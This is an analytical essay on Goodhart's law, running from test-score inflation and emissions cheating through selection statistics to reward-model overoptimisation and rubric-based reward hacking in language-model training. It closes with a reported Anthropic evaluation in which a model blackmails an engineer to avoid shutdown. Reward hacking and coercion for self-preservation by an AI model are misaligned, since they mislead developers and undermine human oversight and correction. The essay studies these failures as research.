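In Education Week (2008), Koretz explains that scores can inflate even when everything on a test is worth teaching. No test can cover a whole subject, so people treat the result as a sign of how pupils would do on the rest. If teachers neglect the untested material, scores rise by more than pupils' knowledge does. Teachers can do this only if they can predict what will be on the test, and past papers usually make that possible.

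The Kentucky comparison shows that the average score on the state test gave a false picture of progress, but not whether the test still distinguished good readers from poor ones. It also covers only two years. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that the state's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP, the national test, did rise between 1994 and 1998. The gains were in some doubt because NAEP had excluded some pupils with disabilities. A researcher compared the excluded children with similar ones who had taken Kentucky's own reading test, and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported. So the researcher still considered the state test informative enough to help check the national one.

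*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, covering reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 across the country from 2009 to 2024. It compares two-year changes on state tests with those on NAEP in 750 cases where the state's test had stayed the same for long enough. On average, the state tests showed 0.05 standard deviations more improvement every two years than NAEP did. But states that improved more on one test generally improved more on the other, with an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the changes after correcting for random error.

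Squaring those correlations shows that the two tests share between 55% and 69% of their variation. The rest can't all be attributed to gaming, because the tests also differ in content and a state may have improved at something that only its own test covers. NAEP also typically tests only about 1,750 pupils in each state, grade and subject, so its two-year changes contain a lot of random error. reardon and colleagues found that a suitably adjusted state result can sometimes estimate the true change on NAEP better than NAEP's own result. A measure that many people have a reason to inflate can therefore be more useful than an independent one if the inflation is fairly uniform and the independent measure is noisy.

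The cause of inflated scores is also disputed. *Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* attributes them to lax test security, and argues that if high stakes alone were responsible, gains should have no connection with security or cheating. In the model above, however, gaming adds an amount equal to the stakes multiplied by gaming ability, so it requires both a reason to game and an opportunity. Better security reduces the opportunity, so security and gains should be linked even if the stakes also matter.

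To show that pupils were worse off, we would need evidence about what they stopped learning, and a slight fall on NAEP in Kentucky is not enough. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, has more direct evidence from early studies of teaching, which found that teachers did not spend time on higher-order thinking when tests covered only simple skills. This harms education, and it could happen even if the test still measured the simple skills accurately.

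### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Carmakers can predict an official emissions test because regulators publish the laboratory procedure. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the test and cut nitrogen oxide emissions during it. Even without such software, a car often emits more on the road than in the laboratory, because drivers accelerate harder, climb hills and use air conditioning. A gap between laboratory and road emissions is therefore not enough to prove gaming.

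An average gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove that the official figures have lost information. Suppose every model emits 40% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory. Buyers can multiply the official figures by 1.4, and the figures still rank the cars correctly. Now suppose one car emits 100 grams per kilometre in the laboratory and 60% more on the road, while another emits 120 grams in the laboratory and 10% more on the road. The first emits 160 grams on the road and the second 132, so a buyer who trusts the official figures will choose the dirtier car. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how much the gap varies between models, which an average for all new cars doesn't show.

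The gap between laboratory and road figures can grow even while emissions fall. If a typical car's laboratory figure drops from 100 grams to 60 while its road figure drops from 110 to 90, the gap grows from 10% to 50%, yet the car emits 18% less on the road. The official figures exaggerate a real improvement. Volkswagen's software was harmful because it let cars emit far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the legal limits, which investigators could establish only by measuring the exhaust outside the official test.

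## Does choosing the highest scorers use up the score's information?

A score can also lose information when nobody tampers with it or games it. This happens when someone keeps only the cases with the highest scores and then uses the same scores to compare them. This selection causes Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional effect.

Suppose an employer tests a large number of applicants, and write

M = G + error

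where M is the score and G, the goal, is how good the applicant would be at the job. Suppose that goal and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.71 with the goal. The employer keeps the top 1%.

1. The cutoff is a score of 3.29, and those who pass have an average score of 3.77.
2. Goal and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of any given score. The average goal among those who pass is therefore 1.88.
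3. Most of those who pass are only just above the cutoff, so the variance of their scores is 0.19 instead of 2.
4. Half the score, which is the best estimate of the goal, now has a variance of 0.19 / 4, or about 0.05. The goal still varies around this estimate with a variance of 0.5, as it did among all applicants.
5. The score now accounts for 0.05 of a total variance of 0.55, or about 9%. Its correlation with the goal is the square root of that, 0.30.

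The same steps work for any cutoff. The last column uses the formula for two bell curves, which is exact for the first row and an upper limit for the others.

| Share kept | Average goal | Correlation of score and goal | Information in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 bits |
| Top 50% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.22 bits |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 bits |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.30 | 0.07 bits |
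| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.25 | 0.05 bits |
| One in a million | 3.50 | 0.19 | 0.03 bits |

The average person in the top 1% would do the job better than about 97% of applicants, so the selection worked. But the score is little help in choosing among them. If two applicants are picked at random from the whole pool, the one with the higher score would do the job better 75% of the time. If both are picked from the top 1%, this falls to 59%.

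After selection, an extra point on the test still predicts half a point more of the goal, but the selected applicants' scores differ by less. Learning that an applicant is in the top 1% gives the employer about 2.7 bits of information about the goal, and the exact score then adds at most 0.07 bits on average. In that sense, the employer has used up the score's information. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would have a correlation of 0.60 with the goal among the same people. Their average score would be 1.88 on the second test, compared with 3.77 on the first, even though none of them had become worse.

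The winner's luck also grows with the number of candidates. *The random analyst* (2026) applies this to a researcher who chooses among many possible analyses by a score, such as goodness of fit, and reports the chosen one's estimate. It shows that even a vanishingly small correlation between the score and the estimate's error can bias the reported estimate if the search is large enough. For example, 50 yes-or-no choices allow about 10¹⁵ analyses. If their scores were independent, the best would be about 8 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of only 0.1 between score and error, the reported estimate would then be about 0.8 standard errors too high. Real analyses of the same data overlap a great deal, so the effect would be smaller.

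### Why admission scores predict poorly among students

American graduate schools have long chosen students partly by undergraduate grades and scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test. Neither predicts success well among the students they admit, and some people have concluded that the GRE is useless. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in *Science* in 1975 that variables used to admit students "must have low correlations" with those students' later success (quoted in the 2017 blog post *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable*).

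One reason is that the most popular universities can insist on excellent scores and grades, so their students hardly differ on either. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it also happened with the employer's top 1%. The second reason is that other universities let a strength in one make up for a weakness in the other. They admit hardly anyone who is weak in both, so among their students a high GRE score tends to go with lower grades. If scores and grades were independent among applicants, and a university admitted the top 10% on their sum, their correlation among those admitted would be −0.71.

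This negative correlation limits how well either can predict alone. If two equally good predictors have a correlation of r with each other and r₁ with success, together they account for 2r₁² / (1 + r) of the variation in success. When r is −0.5, this equals 4r₁². Even if the pair predicted success perfectly, each predictor's correlation with success would be only 0.5. If the pair accounted for 36% of the variation, each correlation would be 0.3.

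In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes gives figures for 111 students admitted by the psychology department at the University of Oregon. An equally weighted sum of GRE score, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19. Dawes took this as evidence that simple formulas beat expert judgement, and many other studies support him. But this comparison is unfair to the committee. Its ratings had decided who got in, so selection had narrowed their range more directly than that of anything else on the application. The 0.19 also came from only 23 students.

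Dawes believed that following rejected applicants could not settle a test's value, because rejection itself changes a career. He thought a university would have to admit some students without using the scores, preferably at random. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* describes a psychology department that came close to this by ignoring the GRE in admissions. GRE scores varied as much among its 138 enrolled students as among its 204 applicants, and the scores' correlations with performance ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, much higher than usual.

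We can't establish the right figure from one small department, but selection could easily produce a gap of this size. *How selective are psychology graduate programs* reports an average selection ratio of 0.11 for psychology PhD programmes. If a programme took the top 11% by GRE score alone, a correlation of 0.6 among applicants would fall to 0.30 among students.

### Can a zero correlation be evidence that a test works?

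Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests*, argue that selecting people on a test score can remove the score's correlation with success among those selected. They simulated 10 million applicants with four traits that all mattered for finishing a degree, and admitted the top 10% on the sum of a test score, grades, letters and a personal statement. In one version, the test score was a random number. Among admitted students, it correlated negatively with finishing, because those who got in on a high random score tended to be weaker in everything else. The correlation was negative even when the simulated university rejected only 5% of applicants. When the test was valid but the university gave it too much weight, the correlation was about zero, even though dropping the test from admissions cut the completion rate from 60% to 55%.

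So a correlation of zero among students is more likely if the test works than if it is useless. Huber and colleagues compare this with height in basketball. Among 540 National Basketball Association players, whose heights ranged from 5 ft 9 in to 7 ft 3 in, they found no significant correlation between height and points scored. Height helps, but a short player has to be exceptional in other ways to reach the league.

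The argument holds only if the committee trades one strength against another and its other criteria do predict success. A negative correlation also wouldn't prove that a test is useless, because in one of the simulations a valid test had a negative relationship with completion once the university took only the top 5%. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations. Correlations among students depend as much on how the university chose them as on what causes success in the wider pool of applicants.

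### Thin and heavy tails

In the employer's case, stricter selection always improved the average goal. Whether that holds in other cases depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare extremely quickly in a bell curve and slowly in a power law, which has a heavy tail and roughly describes large fortunes. The exponential distribution lies between the bell curve and the power law.

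Suppose an able applicant has a goal of 1 and an average applicant has a goal of 0. With a cutoff of 5, the able applicant needs an error of at least 4 to pass, and the average one needs at least 5. The table gives the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is the able applicant's chance of passing divided by the average applicant's, when errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, or a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³.

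| Cutoff | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With bell-curve error, a stricter cutoff makes a pass stronger evidence of ability. With exponential error, it makes no difference. With power-law error, it makes a pass weaker evidence. The ratio of an abler candidate's chance of passing to a weaker candidate's tends towards 1, because an error of at least 20 is almost as likely as an error of at least 19.

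*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), a post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains the difference by the most likely way to get a very high total of goal and error. If both have thin tails, both are probably fairly large, because an extreme value of either is so improbable. If both have heavy tails, one is usually enormous and the other ordinary, and the enormous one is usually whichever has the heavier tail. When the error has the heavier tail, the average goal among those selected rises at first as the cutoff goes up, then falls back to the average for the whole pool.

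Thomas and Kwa call this outcome "catastrophic", but a commenter objected that ending up where one started isn't very bad. The objection is fair for this model because, as long as the error is independent of the goal, better candidates are at least as likely to pass as worse ones. Selection therefore can't push the average goal value below the pool's.

### Four outcomes of extreme selection

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works out what happens to the correlation for several pairs of distributions. With two bell curves it falls to zero, but extremely slowly, as the employer's figures show. (The paper's formula describes the limit, and for the top 1% it gives 0.44 where the exact answer is 0.30.)

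Next, suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with an average of 0.2. Keeping the top 20% raises the average goal from 0.5 to 0.81. Keeping only the top 1%, or the top millionth, also gives 0.81. In all three cases, the correlation between score and goal among those kept is exactly zero. Once the cutoff is above 1, everyone needs some error to reach it, and with exponential error, how far people exceed the cutoff doesn't depend on how much error they needed.

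If the error follows a power law, the correlation turns negative, so among those who pass, applicants with higher scores tend to be slightly less able. Under the power law in the table, errors above x average 1.5x. At a cutoff of 5, an able applicant needs an error of at least 4 to pass. Such errors average 6, which gives a mean score of 7. An average applicant needs an error of at least 5. Such errors average 7.5, which gives a mean score of 7.5.

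When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, its correlation with the score rises towards 1 as selection gets stricter, and the score becomes an excellent guide among the highest scorers. If the error does, the correlation eventually becomes negative, though this can require very strict selection. In one of the paper's examples, where the error was very small, it required selecting about one candidate in four million.

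El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, keeping fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive, and that keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This advice fits a bounded goal with heavy-tailed error. It would be far too cautious if the goal and the error both followed bell curves, since the employer gained 1.88 standard deviations from a score with a correlation of only 0.71.

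*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* keeps the names from the earlier paper but redefines them mainly by the average goal.

| Outcome as the cutoff rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Correlation stays positive | Correlation stays positive and the average goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Not a separate case | Correlation approaches zero but the average goal still approaches its maximum |
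| Weak | Correlation is near zero | Average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation is negative | Average goal approaches its minimum |

The same situation can therefore get different labels. Two bell curves are weak by the first set of definitions and benign by the second. A bounded goal with power-law error is strong by the first set but weak by the second, because the average goal returns to 0.5 rather than 0. The second set is more useful for deciding whether to keep selecting, because that decision depends on the goal. The first set is closer to the question of whether the score can still rank those who passed.

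### When the error depends on the goal

Both of these results assume independent errors, but errors may be larger for some kinds of candidate than for others, or tend to rise when the goal falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and work through two cases.

In the first case, the goal and the error follow bell curves and are correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, raising the cutoff still raises the average goal of those selected. At any given cutoff, a negative correlation makes that average higher. But an employer with a fixed number of jobs does better with a positive correlation, which spreads the scores out so that the top 1% have to clear a higher cutoff. If the goal has a variance of 1 and the error 0.5, the top 1% have an average goal of 2.4 when the covariance is +0.3 and 2.0 when it is −0.3.

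If the error varies more than the goal, choosing the highest scorers can be worse than choosing at random. In the earlier case where weaker candidates were better at gaming, keeping the top 1% of scores at stakes of 6 would select people half a standard deviation worse than average.

In the second case, the goal has a thin tail and the error a heavy one, and the error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The average goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, which makes this strong Goodhart by the new definition. Majka and El-Mhamdi also find, surprisingly, that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This holds for a given cutoff, but a lighter tail also means fewer candidates reach that cutoff. At extreme cutoffs, the average goal roughly equals the share of candidates who pass, whatever the error's tail, so an employer who keeps a fixed share would see little difference.

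El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown a worst case for error that depends on the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is most negative. As the cutoff rises, the average value of the goal among those selected falls without limit.

Making a score more accurate for some people can make it worse for selecting at the extreme. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a goal with a standard deviation of 1 and a score that measures it perfectly for anyone more than one standard deviation from average. For everyone else, the score has an error with a standard deviation of 2. Someone who scores 10 then has either a goal value of 10, which almost nobody has, or a goal value within 1 of the average and an error of at least 9, which is rare but vastly more common. As the score rises, the average goal value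 of people with that score levels off at 1, whereas it would grow without limit if everyone had the larger error.

### What selection from a fixed pool leaves out

All these results treat optimisation as conditioning on a high score within a fixed pool of candidates. This describes an admissions office fairly well, but it is a poorer description of someone who designs new candidates to score highly, because those candidates can be unlike any in the original pool. The relationship between score and goal may not hold for them, and this is the extremal effect. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of smiling faces, which are normally a sign of happy people. In a world with many more lifelike smiling dummies than people, a smiling face would not be evidence of happiness, and it would be odd to describe the dummies as random noise.

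A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows a milder version. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it has already shown, and its designers underestimate how strongly they shift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the designers' estimate of the user's satisfaction had a 0.8 correlation with the true figure. But the setting with the highest estimate gave a true satisfaction of 986, while another setting would have given 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple example compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that an estimate can correlate well with the true figure across the whole range and still be a poor guide at the top.

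Conditioning also doesn't account for the harm an optimiser does by moving resources away from other things people value. Another comment on the post describes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which an optimiser divides a limited budget among several things people value. If its instructions mention only some of them, it takes resources from all the rest. This can happen without any random error.

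*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that chooses its actions to maximise a proxy. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, some proxy with only a few bits of this information will improve on present performance. Selecting too hard from a fixed pool with independent errors at worst wastes effort, whereas an agent that can change the world to raise its score can leave things worse than if it had done nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis of heavy-tailed errors to machine-learning systems trained on human feedback.

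## What happens to a proxy when a machine-learning system is trained on it?

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting its parameters, step by step, so that a score improves. The score is nearly always a proxy, because developers can't measure what they want, such as good answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Climate models are tuned in a similar way, but a large network can have billions of parameters, so it has far more ways to reach a target.

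### Training error

The simplest proxy is training error, the share of its own training examples that a network gets wrong. Developers use it as a stand-in for the network's error on new examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network can get every training example right and still do no better than chance on new ones. The researchers trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, first with the correct labels and then with random ones. Random labels contain no pattern, so nothing a network learns from them can help with new photographs.

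| Network and labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition network, correct labels | 100% | 86% |
| Simpler network, correct labels | 100% | 52% |
| Image-recognition network, random labels | 100% | 10% |

Guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time. A network that has memorised random labels is about as likely to get a perfect training score as one that can recognise a frog, so the score's likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is machine learning's closest parallel to a reading that someone sets by hand, because training brings the number to its target whatever the underlying quantity is. A network also learned 95% of the random labels on a larger collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

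Readings that miss the target are still informative, as with the altered factory gauge. A network that fails even on its training examples has clearly not learned the task. The networks also took somewhat longer to fit random labels than correct ones, so training speed still gave some information that the final error no longer did.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result troubled theorists. The classical explanation was that networks do well on new examples because they can effectively represent only fairly simple patterns. Such a network would fail to fit random labels, so success in training would be evidence of a real pattern. But Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit anything, like the frameworks Worrall considered untested, so only photographs kept out of training could show which networks had learned something useful.

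### Reward models and best-of-n sampling

Nobody has a formula for measuring how helpful an answer is, so chatbot developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model's score serves as a proxy for human preference.

OpenAI's post "Measuring Goodhart's law" describes best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to use a proxy. A language model writes n answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is selection, as with the employer's applicants, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

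To compare different amounts of optimisation, researchers measure how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old probability, then averages this over the answers that the new procedure gives. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If a procedure picked at random from the top 1/n of answers, each of those answers would become n times as likely and the distance would be log n. Best-of-n is slightly less strict, because the best of n answers sometimes falls outside the top 1/n, and its distance is

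log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly, reaching 10 nats only at n = 60,000. To go further, developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### The true reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because it would be expensive to have people judge enough answers to map what happens as optimisation increases. They treated the large model's score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the large model.

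For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted a simple curve:

true reward = d(α − βd)

d is the square root of the KL distance, α determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for simplicity.

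| Answers sampled (n) | KL distance in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4, while the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. Before the peak, a rise in the proxy indicates that the answers are improving. At the peak, a small rise doesn't indicate whether they are better or worse. Beyond the peak, the proxy is informative again, but a higher score now means worse answers.

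Someone who knew the curve could therefore work out the true reward from the proxy at any point, but a developer who sees only the proxy can't tell which side of the peak the model is on. The reversal also applies only to the highest-scoring answers. Among all the answers the language model might write, a higher score can still go with a better answer on average.

After the true reward falls from its peak, the answers can still be better than they were before optimisation. At n = 60,000, the true reward in the example is a third below its best but still well above zero. It would take more than 24 million samples per question to do worse than picking an answer at random.

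Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect, because with independent bell-curve error in the proxy, the true reward would keep rising, as the average goal did for the employer. Optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so its predictions about them are unreliable. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length anyone wants. Larger reward models made the fall gentler, as we would expect if they scored unfamiliar answers more accurately.

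The experiment's design lets it measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not any gap between what people prefer when they compare answers and what is good for them.

### How common is the fall?

Optimising for an imperfect proxy doesn't always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n sampling still picks the best of them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities as optimisation increases: the true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that best-of-n sampling eventually lowers accuracy on some sets of problems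 but not on others, and explains the difference with the mathematics of extreme values.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) counted how often training an agent on a proxy made the true reward fall from an earlier peak. They used small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and paired randomly chosen true rewards with proxies that resembled them to varying degrees. The true reward fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for language models, but their explanation of the fall is more general.

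Suppose an agent can divide up to 10 hours between two tasks. The proxy gives 3 points per hour for task A and 1 for task B, while the true reward is 1 point per hour for A and 2 for B.

1. The agent starts with no work done and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which is three hours of A for each hour of B. The true reward rises too.
2. The hours run out at 7.5 of A and 2.5 of B. The proxy is now 25 and the true reward 12.5.
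3. The agent can now raise the proxy only by moving hours from B to A. Each hour moved adds 2 points to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward.
4. When all 10 hours go to A, the proxy is 30 and the true reward has fallen to 10.

The proxy reward and the true reward rise together until the agent reaches a limit on what it can do. After that, further training raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. This happens even though nothing in the example is random or unfamiliar, so a proxy can become negatively related to the true reward even if it measures everything it covers without error. Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls, but the developer has to know how different the two rewards could be.

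Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that a curve from Gao and colleagues' work describes the results of these methods well.

### When a small change is enough

Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping that the reward model will stay reliable close to that behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the fall in true reward, but didn't give a higher true reward at any given distance from the original model.

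Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail entirely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², and training a language model makes one in every 1,000 of its answers have an error above 10,000. This raises the average proxy score by at least 10. The other 999 answers are as good as before, so average quality hardly changes, and the KL distance is only about 0.01 nats. If instead one answer in every 100,000 has an error above a million, the average proxy score still rises by at least 10, but the KL distance falls to about 0.00015 nats. In this way the proxy can grow without limit while the true reward stays where it started and the penalty almost vanishes.

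If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that would get an extreme score, they found only modest gains. This makes the worst case unlikely for those two models. It doesn't establish that their true reward could rise without limit, because that also requires independence, which the researchers think real errors probably violate.

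A score with an upper limit rules out this particular failure. It doesn't rule out a decline, as experiments with more recent models show.

### Measurements on current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the height of the peak rises roughly with the square root of log M. This 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%.

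Their theory assumes that answers are random draws from a bell curve and that comparisons are the only information about which draws are good. The best of M such draws is only about √(2 log M) standard deviations above average, and more optimisation can't find quality that the comparisons don't capture. The theory therefore implies that the safe KL distance grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The measurements are better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula, since for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well as its square root.

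Many developers now use another kind of proxy for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a second language model checks which criteria each answer meets. The score is the weighted share of criteria met, so it can't exceed 100%.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way on medical questions. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge both marked the model's answers to a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. When they repeated the experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak.

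The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias can't make one curve turn down while the other goes up, but the judge's errors could have changed as the answers did. So Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers themselves, which had become more uniform and template-like.

They also trained models leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step. In the science experiment, the three versions ended with training rewards between 94.8% and 96.3%, but the stronger judge scored them 50.4%, 56.8% and 57.4%. The training reward had become almost useless for telling which version was best, and the version with the highest reward was not the best.

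Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the training judge's decisions on individual criteria with those of a panel of three leading models. Before training, a cheap judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. During training, among criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, a newly credited criterion was more likely to be a mistake than a real improvement. Agreement before training was therefore a poor guide to the judge's reliability during training, because training favours answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

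The model's quality, as measured by a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, it had lost a quarter of its gain over its starting score. The training reward did not reflect this decline, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.

With a stronger training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, with no upward trend, and the medical benchmark score kept improving. However, judges who compared the answers as a whole preferred the original model, while judges who used the rubric preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers covered more points, as the rubric asked, but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A stronger judge makes fewer errors in applying the rubric, but can't add criteria that the rubric leaves out.

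Updating the proxy during training may help only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new expert scores corrected a reward model that predicted only a numerical score, but the language model over-optimised it again within 200 steps of every correction.

### A proxy with no information to lose

The proxy in these experiments was a good guide at first, but Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately used a bad one. They trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not its answer was correct. The average proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while its correlation with correctness stayed around zero, ending at −0.02.

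Accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because the model had mostly stopped giving an answer, not because its legal ability had collapsed. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the final line where the answer belonged. The share of responses with a proper answer fell from 90% to 11%. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, though the 66% is based on only about 35 answers.

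Whether training made the model worse depends on how one counts a missing answer. Sahoo and Shenk measured true reward by giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. This score stayed near zero throughout, because right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out before training and the model gave few of either afterwards. The model was no worse by that measure, but it was worse for a client who needed an answer.

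### Should there be a limit on optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses this kind of failure to argue for a general limit on how far developers should optimise AI systems meant for a wide range of tasks. Training never satisfies its stated objective perfectly, and no stated objective fully captures what the developer wants. The trained system's behaviour therefore always differs somewhat from what the developer wants, and strong optimisation may amplify the difference. Nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to harm the true goal, and a capable system that pursues the wrong goal may resist correction. The paper concludes that developers should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of their models.

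The paper argues convincingly that some discrepancy is unavoidable, but its case that this leads to harm is weaker. It relies on results from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi, which it acknowledges cover only specific families of distributions. It also says that nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy for a real system, yet calls the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default". If the tail is unknown, the mathematics alone can't show that the harmful case is the likely one. The paper's reason for expecting harm, which is reasonable but not based on measurement, is that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, any of which could go wrong.

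It is also unclear where to set the proposed limit, since nobody can tell whether it falls before the breaking point without knowing where that point is. Gao and colleagues did predict the course of the decline well beyond their data, and Mahmoud and colleagues located a peak with an independent check. But both groups had a better judge than the one they trained on, and developers may lack one when a system's work is too difficult for anyone to assess. The case for a margin is therefore strongest where independent checks are weakest and a mistake would be hard to undo.

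### Training on cases like the test

Developers also test the behaviour of models that have a reason to misbehave. In one test, a model works as an agent for a fictional organisation and can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the AI company Anthropic tried to reduce this behaviour in its Claude models. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests of this kind.

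| Training examples | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with the AI behaving well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics and values | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated its misbehaviour on the test, but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations. Training on the advice examples produced the same test score with far less data, and the resulting model also did better in an audit.

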